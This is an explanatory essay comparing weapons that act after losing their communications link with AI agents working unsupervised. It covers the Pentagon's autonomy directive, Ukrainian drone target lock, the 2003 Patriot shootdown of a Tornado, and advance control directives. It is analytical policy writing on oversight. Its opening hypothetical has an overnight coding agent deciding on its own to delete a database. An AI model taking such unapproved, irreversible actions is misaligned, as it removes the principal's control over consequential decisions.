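# Military autonomy without communications as a precedent for overseeing AI agents

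## What does it mean to act without a human in the loop?

Armed forces have long sent crews, and later machines, to places where orders could not reach them, so commanders have had to decide beforehand what those crews and machines may do. AI agents, programs that carry out long chains of actions on someone's behalf, now pose a similar problem. If jamming cuts an attack drone's control signal two minutes before it reaches its target, the drone must either break off or continue without its pilot. Similarly, a programmer might ask an agent to repair a faulty program and then go to bed. Overnight, the agent reaches a point where deleting an old database would speed up the repair. In both cases, a decision comes up and no human is there to make it. An important difference is that the pilot has no way to answer, while the programmer can answer once awake.

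### Why links fail, and what an agent is

A military system is communications-denied when it cannot exchange messages with a commander or operator. A jammer can cause this by flooding a radio frequency with noise that drowns out the operator's signal. Distance also weakens the signal, and hills, buildings and the curve of the earth can block it. Sometimes the aircraft's own movement breaks the connection. The Hornet, a strike drone in Ukrainian service, connects to its pilot through a Starlink satellite terminal and can lose the satellite in a steep dive. Commanders also sometimes choose silence, because any transmission can reveal a position. A submarine on patrol may still receive orders without answering them, which leaves the sender unsure whether an order arrived and whether it still fits the situation.

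El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, described the common remedy to Business Insider. The pilot finds the target on the video feed and marks it for the guidance software. The software then tracks it, and if jamming cuts the video or the command channel, the drone continues to the marked object. This "target lock" covers the last seconds of a flight, so the two-minute gap in the example above is already long for it. A specialist interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned of another risk with longer gaps, that a drone flying 200 kilometres on its own could develop an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

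Such software lets pilots carry out some attacks that would otherwise be impossible. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) quotes a pilot who recalled a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank and said he could not have hit it without the extra guidance. Drones with autonomous guidance need no link to an operator, so analysts at RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, call them immune to jamming. This is true of the control link, but drones that rely on satellite navigation can still have that signal jammed. Some avoid the problem by comparing camera images with stored maps.

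An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. In an example from Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, a chatbot suggests the best season for a trip to Italy, whereas an agent books the flights, reserves the hotel and adjusts the itinerary. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, describes how an agent built on a language model takes in a goal, plans steps, uses tools such as a database or a search engine, assesses the results and repeats the sequence until it reaches the goal. An agent's principal is the person or body that gave it its authority and on whose behalf it acts. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, also count autonomous drones and weapons as AI agents, so under their definition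 military autonomy and AI agents partly overlap.

### Which loop?

The standard vocabulary developed around weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classified robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human *on* the loop, it does both while an operator supervises and can override it. With a human *out of* the loop, it does both without any human input.

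Writers on AI agents have adopted these terms almost unchanged. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses "in the loop" to mean that a person approves every consequential action before it runs, "on the loop" to mean that a person watches alerts or a dashboard and steps in on exceptions, and "out of the loop" to mean that the agent acts alone with occasional guidance. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace the phrase "human in the loop" to several sources. Aviation contributed the idea of a person who prevents unintended harm, the debate on autonomous weapons contributed the idea of a person who authorizes consequential actions, and machine learning contributed the idea of a person whose responses help train the system. The user of a present-day agent may have all of these roles at once.

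US weapons policy has its own terms, and commentators disagree on how these correspond to "in the loop" and "on the loop." Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) equates "semi-autonomous" with a human in the loop, while *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, uses the same word for a human on the loop.

Even if everyone agreed on terms, whether a human is in the loop would still depend on which decision is meant. An essay in the magazine Providence illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot's radar picks up an aircraft as a "track", and the pilot establishes that the track is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the track and calculates the best course to intercept it. The pilot makes the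 decision to attack the aircraft, but no human has any part in choosing the course of the final approach. The step between these is harder to classify, because the pilot's judgment applies to the aircraft being attacked only if the missile's radar finds the same one the pilot had in mind.

The same thing happens with the programmer's agent. The programmer chose the goal and is in the loop for that decision, but the agent chose the database. Calling the arrangement "human in the loop" or "out of the loop" hides who decided on the deletion, and when. The Providence essay proposes starting from the human's task and asking where a machine can help, instead of starting from the machine's loop and looking for a place to put the human. For oversight, the equivalent is to list the decisions that matter and ask whether a person made each one.

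### No link, slow link, unattended link

A decision can escape a human in three quite different situations, and discussions of autonomy often run them together.

1. **No link.** The operator and the system cannot exchange messages. The jammed drone is here, and so is a submarine keeping radio silence.
2. **Slow link.** Messages get through, but the action is over before a person can understand it and respond.
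3. **Unattended link.** Messages get through and there would be time to respond, but nobody is paying attention.

Strictly speaking, a system is communications-denied only if it has no link. Most AI agents run on networked computers and their principals can reach them at any time, so their problem is nearly always that the link is slow or that nobody is monitoring it.

The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which defend against missiles and rockets, have crews within reach of the controls. But *Warfare* notes that such systems often have to act where human oversight is impractical, because a person cannot monitor and react nearly as fast as the machine. Human Rights Watch therefore counted a weapon as fully autonomous in 2012 if it had a human on the loop whose supervision was too limited to matter. Blycha and colleagues trace the worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who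 in 1960 described machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that the user lacks the information to intervene before it is complete. An agent that trades across many markets within milliseconds fits his description, and so, less dramatically, does a coding agent that produces plans, tool calls and text faster than its user can read them.

Military links can also go unattended. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of uncrewed vessels that cross deep ocean at a few knots, where so little happens for so long that no watchkeeper could stay properly informed. With AI agents, inattention more often comes from repetition. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one permission request after another stop looking closely at what they approve. The user is present and the record shows an approval, but the user may not have judged whether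 the action should go ahead.

The best public figures on how often agents act without a human in the loop come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users, where a turn is the work an agent does between starting and next stopping. Many of them seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on it, rather than to have stopped supervising. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

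Across Anthropic's wider business traffic, 73% of tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) appeared to have a human involved in some way. That figure warrants some caution because Claude did the classifying, the data cover one company and end in early 2026, and a person "involved in some way" may not have been paying attention. Still, an agent working alone through the night was an extreme case at that point.

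The distinction matters because a late order has a different effect in each situation. Revocation, the withdrawal of authority by a message sent after the task has begun, is impossible without a link. Over a slow link, it arrives too late to stop the first action but may stop later ones. Over an unattended link, it would work if someone sent it, so an alarm that wakes the programmer might solve her problem, whereas the drone's designers need onboard guidance. The situations can also combine. The link is unattended while the programmer sleeps, and it may be too slow when she wakes.

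### Judgment before, during and after

Human judgment can affect a system's action at three points. Beforehand, a person can set pre-authorized bounds, which are limits on what the system may do, including which actions are reserved for a human. At the moment of action, a person can approve, correct or stop it. Afterwards, a person can examine what happened, repair what is repairable, hold someone responsible and change the bounds for next time. When the communications link is missing, slow or unattended, human control at the moment of action is lost or weakened, and its functions have to be served by the bounds set beforehand and the review afterwards.

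*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) uses the military distinction between command, which sets intent and initial conditions, and control, which modifies conditions as events unfold. When the link is lost, the commander can no longer exercise control, but the command already given still applies. Many Western armies train for this through mission command, which has roots in the Prussian army. The commander states the purpose, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to get there. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to extend mission command to machines, arguing that constant human control assumes low autonomy and micromanagement. But mission command rests on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and their answer to whether machines can meet its principles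 is "Yes and No" for several of them.

Devitt asks most directly whether a person can authorize actions in advance that will happen too fast or too slowly for anyone to follow. Her model is the advance care directive, in which patients decide on their medical treatment for a time when they can no longer speak for themselves. With an "advance control directive", people would likewise authorize an autonomous system's actions ahead of time. Those who sign it would first have to learn how the system behaves, for instance by watching simulations that slow down fast operations and speed up slow ones. Devitt describes how to prepare such a directive but leaves its legal and ethical limits to be worked out case by case.

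The war in Ukraine already shows how far in advance people can choose what to strike. With target lock, a pilot picks out a specific object seconds before impact. In the June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, according to Ukraine's account as relayed in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, drones that lost their signal followed a preplanned route, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. People had still chosen the targets, but earlier and in more general terms, so the software had more to get right.

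Reviewing an action afterward is more useful for an office agent than for a weapon, because nobody can undo a strike. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample appeared irreversible, so a morning review may often come in time to undo mistakes made overnight. That figure covers individual actions, however, and a series of reversible steps can still produce a result that is hard to reverse.

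When nobody can judge an AI agent's action as it happens, how far can the methods that armed forces use before and after an action make up for that missing judgment, and where do those methods stop working?

Blycha and colleagues explicitly compare AI agents with military systems that are out of contact. Their legal scheme for agents relies on "judgment written in advance" and has a version for such military systems. It leaves anything the written clauses don't settle to a later, recorded decision. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* finds that an agent's functions (sensing, deciding, acting and learning) closely parallel theories of command.

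Critics object to different parts of the scheme. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues that human review, the middle moment, suits a narrow tool with a checkable output, but that a general-purpose system automates the very analysis the reviewer would need to do. If so, the other two moments deserve more attention. Mitchell and colleagues disagree about where to look, arguing that people must assess a flexible agent while it runs because nobody can list in advance everything it might do, and that developers should redesign agents to make this possible. Davidovic objects to the military precedent itself. Weapons diplomacy has relied heavily on human judgment before deployment, and she holds that agents built on language models leave that judgment with little effect because they take over the initiative and the interpretation of what the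 commander wanted.

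## What may a weapon do once its link is lost?

The most detailed public rules on this question are American. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) governs how the US armed forces design, buy, test and use weapons that do part of their work without an operator. It replaced the 2012 version. The directive is internal policy, not a statute. It does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has also used armed drones, and it leaves out unarmed vehicles, mines and cyber capabilities.

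Under the 2023 text, a weapon that loses its link may still attack a target that an operator selected before the link failed, provided it can finish within the time and area that its commander intended. A weapon that finds its own targets may also keep working out of contact, but in most cases senior officials must have approved it twice before anyone could use it.

### Who selected the target

A weapon's category under the directive depends on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

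A semi-autonomous weapon may, on its own, search for possible targets, track them, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer the final approach. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also qualify as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. The AMRAAM missile described earlier would qualify because the pilot has already decided which aircraft to attack.

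The 2012 text left the phrase "specific target groups" in the definition unexplained. In the 2023 text, it means a discrete group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks or flight of aircraft, and not a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, reports that the phrase had caused considerable confusion. In *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the directive, he calls this its most significant clarification.

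Suppose an operator picks out one truck on a drone's video feed, and jamming then cuts the link. The drone may still follow and strike that truck, and it remains a semi-autonomous weapon. Now suppose the truck passes under some trees and a similar truck comes out. If the software mistakes the second truck for the first and the drone strikes it, the strike is an "unintended engagement" under the directive, meaning force against something that commanders and operators did not intend to target. If the designers built the drone to move on to the next truck of the same model, it is an autonomous weapon and different approvals apply. An observer on the ground might not be able to tell these two cases apart.

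### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine's drones are the best-known case of weapons finishing an attack while out of contact. The Pentagon's directive does not bind Ukraine, but under its terms the target lock described earlier is semi-autonomous, because the pilot selected the individual target and the software supplied only what the directive calls terminal guidance. In the few seconds between the pilot's decision and impact, a civilian could walk into the blast area, and the pilot would have no way to call off the strike.

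The drones that flew on without a signal in Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases are harder to classify. If planners assigned them particular aircraft at a particular base, those aircraft could count as a specific target group. If the software searched for any bomber of a given model, the drones were autonomous weapons under the 2023 definition.

It is difficult to judge from the evidence above how much terminal guidance improves the odds of a hit. The pilot who told Reuters that he could not have made a 20-kilometre strike without it was describing one success. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, but that figure does not separate drones with terminal guidance from those that a pilot flies all the way to the target.

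A fair comparison of hit rates would count every drone launched, including those lost before the pilot could mark a target, and would compare flights under similar jamming. A rate calculated only from lock-on leaves out the earlier losses, which the software cannot prevent. Manufacturers and drone units also benefit from a high rate, so any rate from them needs to be reported with the method used to calculate it.

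### The lost-communications clause

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) addressed lost links for semi-autonomous weapons on board uncrewed platforms or integrated with them. It required designers to ensure that if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorized human operator had not already selected.

The 2023 text has no such sentence. Scharre does not mention the omission in his notes, which cover only the changes he considers most significant, and neither does Human Rights Watch in its critical review of the new version.

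They may have passed over it because the practical effect is smaller than it appears. In 2012 the clause stood in a list of weapons that could skip senior review. A drone built to look for new targets after jamming fell outside that list, so it needed senior approval, which it could in principle get. In the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon skips senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to operate as an autonomous weapon. A drone that switches to choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it goes before the same kind of panel as it would have in 2012.

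The two versions of the directive differ more when nobody intended the weapon to pick a new target. The 2012 clause required designers to guard against that foreseeable fault when the link is lost. The 2023 test depends on how a weapon is meant to work, so it does not cover a drone that switches to a new target because jamming has confused its software. That case now falls under the general duty to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, and the directive lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing (feeding a system false signals) among the possible causes of failure. But the 2012 clause gave testers something definite to check. They could cut the link and see whether the drone picked a new target.

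The older sentence is also the more useful precedent for AI agents. It required that losing contact never widen a system's scope, meaning the targets or actions its authority covers. An agent whose principal has stopped answering could follow the same rule without judging how serious the situation is.

Even in 2012, though, the clause covered only semi-autonomous weapons. Neither version has an equivalent clause for autonomous weapons that lose contact with their human supervisors.

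### Time, area and the duty to stop

The provision that now matters most applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe, geographic area, and other relevant constraints that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only the timeframe. Human Rights Watch, which is critical of the directive as a whole, considers the added geographic limit a positive development.

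With a working link, the weapon can comply by ending the engagement or obtaining operator input. Without one, it has to end the engagement. In the truck example, if the truck leaves the area that the commander had in mind and the drone is still in contact with its operator, the operator can decide whether it should follow, but a jammed drone has to give up the attack. The clause does not specify what the drone should do next, such as fly home, circle or destroy itself.

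This duty applies when the weapon cannot finish as intended, not whenever it loses its link. A jammed drone that is still within its time and area limits can carry on. The drafters accepted that a weapon might have to operate without communications, which makes sense for a force that expects jamming, because an enemy could otherwise stop its weapons with a radio transmitter.

Scharre concludes from the clause that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. That seems right, but the clause sets no maximum for either. The bounds come from the intentions of the commander and operator, so a search lasting days over a large stretch of sea could comply if they intended it. The clause also depends on their having formed a definite intention and on someone having translated it into something the software can check. "Destroy the launchers before they move"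 is a clear enough order for a crew, but it doesn't give a drone a time limit or a geographic boundary.

The standard of proof is also lower. In 2012 testing and training had to "ensure" that weapons would behave this way, but since 2023 they have only had to "provide sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch objects to the weaker phrase. The new wording is arguably more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure how software will behave against an enemy who is trying to confuse it, but it leaves reviewers to decide how much confidence is enough.

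### Who approves a weapon that chooses for itself

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before it is fielded. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third approval comes from the under secretary for research and engineering before development and from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

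At the first stage, reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, meets the time-and-area requirement, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. At the second, they look for evidence from realistic tests, a completed legal review, a plan for monitoring the weapon in use, and proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

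Some weapons do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, as long as they fire only at equipment and not at people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against equipment;
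- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks, against equipment.

The exceptions for supervised weapons depend heavily on the link, because an operator must be able to intervene and end an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage. The 2012 text exempted these weapons from senior approval only if they defended bases or platforms with people on them. Scharre points out that those people had physical control over the weapon and could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text dropped that condition, so the navy could now put a defensive gun on an uncrewed boat and supervise it over a network without senior approval. If an enemy then jams the network, the gun can still select and fire at incoming objects, but nobody can stop it. The directive does not specify whether the exemption still applies once the supervision that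 justified it is lost. The general duties on failure, time and area do still apply.

A weapon already in service needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer fits. Combatant commanders, the officers who run US operations in a region or a field of warfare, must also make sure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that would require senior approval it does not have. Both rules would apply to an update that let a semi-autonomous drone look for new targets when jammed. The rule on changes matters for software agents too, because a developer can alter an agent's behaviour overnight without changing anything its users see.

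The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the three reviewing officials had to request the waiver, and it could not extend to the legal review. Under the 2023 text, any one of four officials can request it. The waiver paragraph no longer excludes the legal review, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to ensure that legal reviews take place.

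It is hard to tell from outside how strictly the department applies these rules. Human Rights Watch cites a spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. In January 2023, an official briefing civil society groups declined to comment on individual systems. The lack of reviews up to 2019 could mean that the directive discouraged people from proposing autonomous weapons, or that program offices categorized their weapons in ways that avoided review. Such avoidance is less likely under the 2023 version, which requires the department to document each decision that a weapon is exempt.

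KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) provides more recent evidence of how well the Pentagon follows a related set of rules. It reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI.

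Those principles come from a 2021 memo that the department does not treat as binding. The sample was small and mixed weapons with other tools, some of them at an early stage. The results therefore cannot show that any weapon violated Directive 3000.09. But the directive does require monitoring after fielding, which matters most for weapons that no one can watch while they operate.

### No rule that a human must be in the loop

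The directive's central standard is that commanders and operators of these weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human in the loop. The standard's wording has not changed since 2012, and Scharre describes it as a centrepiece of the US position in international talks.

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version explains what level is appropriate or who decides. The standard is vague on purpose, because a ship under missile attack and a drone hunting for a vehicle in a town call for different amounts of human involvement. A rule requiring a person to approve each shot would prohibit defences that the navy has used for decades. For a weapon out of contact, the standard allows all the human judgment to come before launch, in the choice of target, place, time and weapon. The commander and the reviewers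 must decide whether that is appropriate in a given case.

Officials sometimes describe a stricter policy than the written one. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a Pentagon official who said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This may accurately describe how the department uses its newer AI tools, but the directive sets out a procedure for approving weapons that do select and strike targets by themselves. Scharre also notes that the navy's Aegis system and the army's Patriot missile defences have modes with varying levels of autonomy. Whether the official's statement is accurate therefore largely depends on what the official meant by "AI technologies" and "critical".

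According to the same Bloomberg report, the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine sets out the official procedures US forces use to decide what to fire at. A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and it suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not provide them. Bloomberg's reporters saw the document, which is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

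The chapter is a forecast and does not authorize anyone to use such a weapon now. If a human has to initiate each action, no new action begins after the link is lost. If the AI initiates actions and a human only monitors them, as the chapter foresees, the actions continue unmonitored unless the designers have added a separate rule that stops them. This shift would make a clause like the one from 2012 more important, and the clause would also have to cover autonomous weapons.

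### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war, the administration's name for the secretary of defense, 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, with a review every year after that. The Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) dates the memorandum to June 5, so the deadline was September 3. It is unclear whether the department issued the update. If it did, the clauses described above may have changed, and the lost-communications rule may have been restored.

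Under the memorandum, the updated directive must ensure the adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit a broader policy of speeding up the military use of AI while keeping it reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines a system as controllable if people can watch what it does and what results, and can correct it when necessary. Nobody can do either during a jammed flight. The memorandum does not specify whether the definition covers a weapon's whole service life or each mission, so the directive's drafters could read it either way. If it covers the whole service life, testing beforehand and correction between missions would satisfy it. If it applies to each mission, a communications-denied weapon would need some substitute on board, such as a timer or a boundary that its targeting software cannot change.

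Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a unit in combat from a supplier who disagrees with the mission, and leaves only the government able to revoke the system.

The Pentagon is reorganizing to get more of these weapons into service. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Its planners intend to propose a commander by January 7, 2027, and to reach initial operating capability by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

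The command "remains a concept", according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The plan does not by itself change who must approve an autonomous weapon. But a headquarters ordered to build uncrewed forces quickly would probably send more weapons to the same few reviewers, and would have more occasions to cite urgent need.

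### The dispute among states

The directive does not bind other governments, and many of them want something firmer. By early 2023, Human Rights Watch reported, more than 70 countries regarded a new treaty on autonomous weapons as necessary, urgent and achievable. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has proposed its own limits, agreed. Human Rights Watch wants such a treaty to ban weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate the rest. The United States opposed negotiating new law and instead proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which won little support.

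Part of the disagreement is over the words "judgment" and "control", and the choice matters when a link is lost. A commander can exercise judgment before launch and then lose contact. Control, as Human Rights Watch uses the word, includes the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm, and a person with no link can no longer perform that act. The US drafters deleted several references to control in 2023, and an official explained that the word had raised questions about how it differed from judgment.

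A treaty built on control would therefore have to settle whether limits set before launch count as control during flight. If they do, a short mission against a known target in an empty area might be allowed, and the two camps would disagree less than their different terms imply. Otherwise, the treaty would prohibit most weapons that select targets while out of contact. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, states allowed two years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be legally binding.

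## How is authority written down before a mission?

Whether limits set before launch amount to control depends partly on how much they leave to the crew or machine carrying out the order. "Destroy the radar at these coordinates" leaves far less to them than "defend this base" does. Armed forces have several standard ways of writing limits that fall between these extremes, and each leaves a different decision to the crew or machine.

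### What each kind of bound leaves open

If planners send a drone to attack a particular enemy air-defence radar, they have chosen the target and the drone only has to find it. To do that, its software must establish that the object in view is the radar the planners meant. The software may not detect that someone has parked a bus beside the radar since the last photograph.

Planners who don't know where the radars are can name a class of target instead, such as any radar of a given model within a given valley. The drone then chooses which one to attack. The planners have judged that every radar in the class is worth attacking, without having seen any of them.

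The software recognizes targets by identification criteria, such as the frequency of a signal, a shape in a thermal image or, for something in flight, its speed and course. It relies on these measurable features because no sensor can detect the category "enemy radar" directly. Whoever sets the criteria decides how closely an object must resemble the commander's intended target. Wide criteria will include unusual radars and perhaps some airport equipment, and criteria narrow enough to exclude that equipment will miss a radar that the enemy has modified.

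Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. They often depend on circumstances, such as whether someone has shown hostile intent. Soldiers train to interpret phrases like "hostile intent". For a machine, someone has to convert the phrase into criteria, and that person makes much of the judgment a soldier would otherwise make.

A no-strike list names hospitals, places of worship and other sites that a force may not attack. A building's absence from the list does not make it a lawful target, and a clinic that opened last week may be missing, so a force also needs other rules.

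Air-defence crews also follow a firing rule that commanders can change from hour to hour. In US and NATO usage, "weapons free" lets a crew fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. "Weapons tight" limits the crew to targets it has identified as hostile. "Weapons hold" forbids firing except in self-defence or on a direct order.

Free lets a crew fire on aircraft it cannot identify, and tight does not. A commander who chooses free therefore risks shooting down a friendly aircraft whose radio has failed, while one who chooses tight risks letting an attacker through. Neither setting helps the crew identify aircraft. Even under hold, a crew that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile may fire in self-defence.

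### The Patriot battery in Kuwait

A US Army Patriot battery made that mistake on the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war. It shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

The battery's crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The Patriot's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but received no answer. The track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired.

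The battery's crew had complied with their rules of engagement. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". The Board listed eight contributory factors, most of which were in place before the aircraft took off.

One was the criteria, which were "very broad" because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. A fighter descending towards its base could meet them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also found that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.

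Identification failed both on the aircraft and at the battery. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send queries in the encrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Neither a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder nor a hostile missile replies to a query, and the criteria counted the lack of a reply as a sign of a missile. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but a crew could follow it only if they knew about the failure.

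The battery also had poor communications. Its own equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. It was therefore not strictly cut off, but it lacked the data link that would have shown the crew the wider air picture. The Board thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognize the Tornado as friendly. It also suspected that the poor connection had made the missing codes harder to get.

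Soldiers decided to fire, but they had little basis for questioning the system's classification. They had about a minute, and the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

FlightGlobal (2004) reports that a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April, killing the pilot, and that a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the system had targeted it. The Tornado shootdown was therefore not an isolated case. But calculating an error rate from these three incidents would require a count of the friendly aircraft that flew past Patriot batteries unharmed.

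The commanders wanted crews to fire at anti-radiation missiles, but the rules let them fire at anything that met the criteria. The two groups overlap heavily, but the Tornado met the criteria without being a missile. Any limit written as measurable criteria leaves a gap like this between what is intended and what is allowed, even when crews follow it perfectly. Tighter criteria would have narrowed the gap, at the risk of ignoring a real missile with an unusual flight profile. The Board's solution was to use knowledge of the local threat, since a battery facing Iraq did not need to recognize every anti-radiation missile in the world.

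### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes an advance control directive to bring such knowledge in before the mission. A team including the commander, lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience would work through scenarios in simulation and then write down what the system may do. The document would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is fit for, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and appetite for risk. It would also assign responsibility, separating behaviour the manufacturer designed from behaviour the commander authorized, and specify what the system must record.

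Her model would include the older kinds of limits. She points to Australia's existing controls on weapons, under which the decision to use a weapon already comes with targeting permissions, operating parameters and rules of engagement. The directive would add the reasoning behind them. If someone had written a directive for the Patriot, they might have asked, when filling in the entry on operating conditions, whether worldwide missile criteria suited Kuwait.

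Directives of this kind would be longer and more rigid than orders for people, which leave room for interpretation. A machine's directive has to specify many more options and the conditions for each, and it also has to cover inaction. For example, Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel that passes a stranded boat should help if doing so would reveal its position. If planners don't anticipate this case, they have in effect decided that the vessel will sail on.

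Detailed plans can also be dangerous. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. She concludes that both commanders and autonomous systems have to be agile. That is hard to reconcile with a system that cannot deviate from what its commander authorized.

The medical precedent is also weaker than it first appears. Advance care directives emerged in the 1970s so that patients could refuse unwanted treatment, such as tube feeding, near the end of life. Devitt acknowledges that they have been of some use, for example to dementia patients, but that extensive evidence shows they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and conversations held beforehand are rarely thorough enough to cover what happens.

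She replies that machines, unlike people, can be limited to a few functions that planners understand well and will not change their minds about the agreement. This addresses unexpected behaviour by the machine, but the medical directives failed largely because of unexpected circumstances, which are more common on a battlefield than in a hospital ward.

The two documents also differ morally, because patients sign for their own bodies, while a commander signs for what may happen to other people who have not consented. Devitt answers a related objection, that commanders do not put themselves at risk by signing, by noting that they could face legal liability and lasting psychological harm. Those risks give commanders a reason to take care, but they do not provide the consent that gives the medical document its authority.

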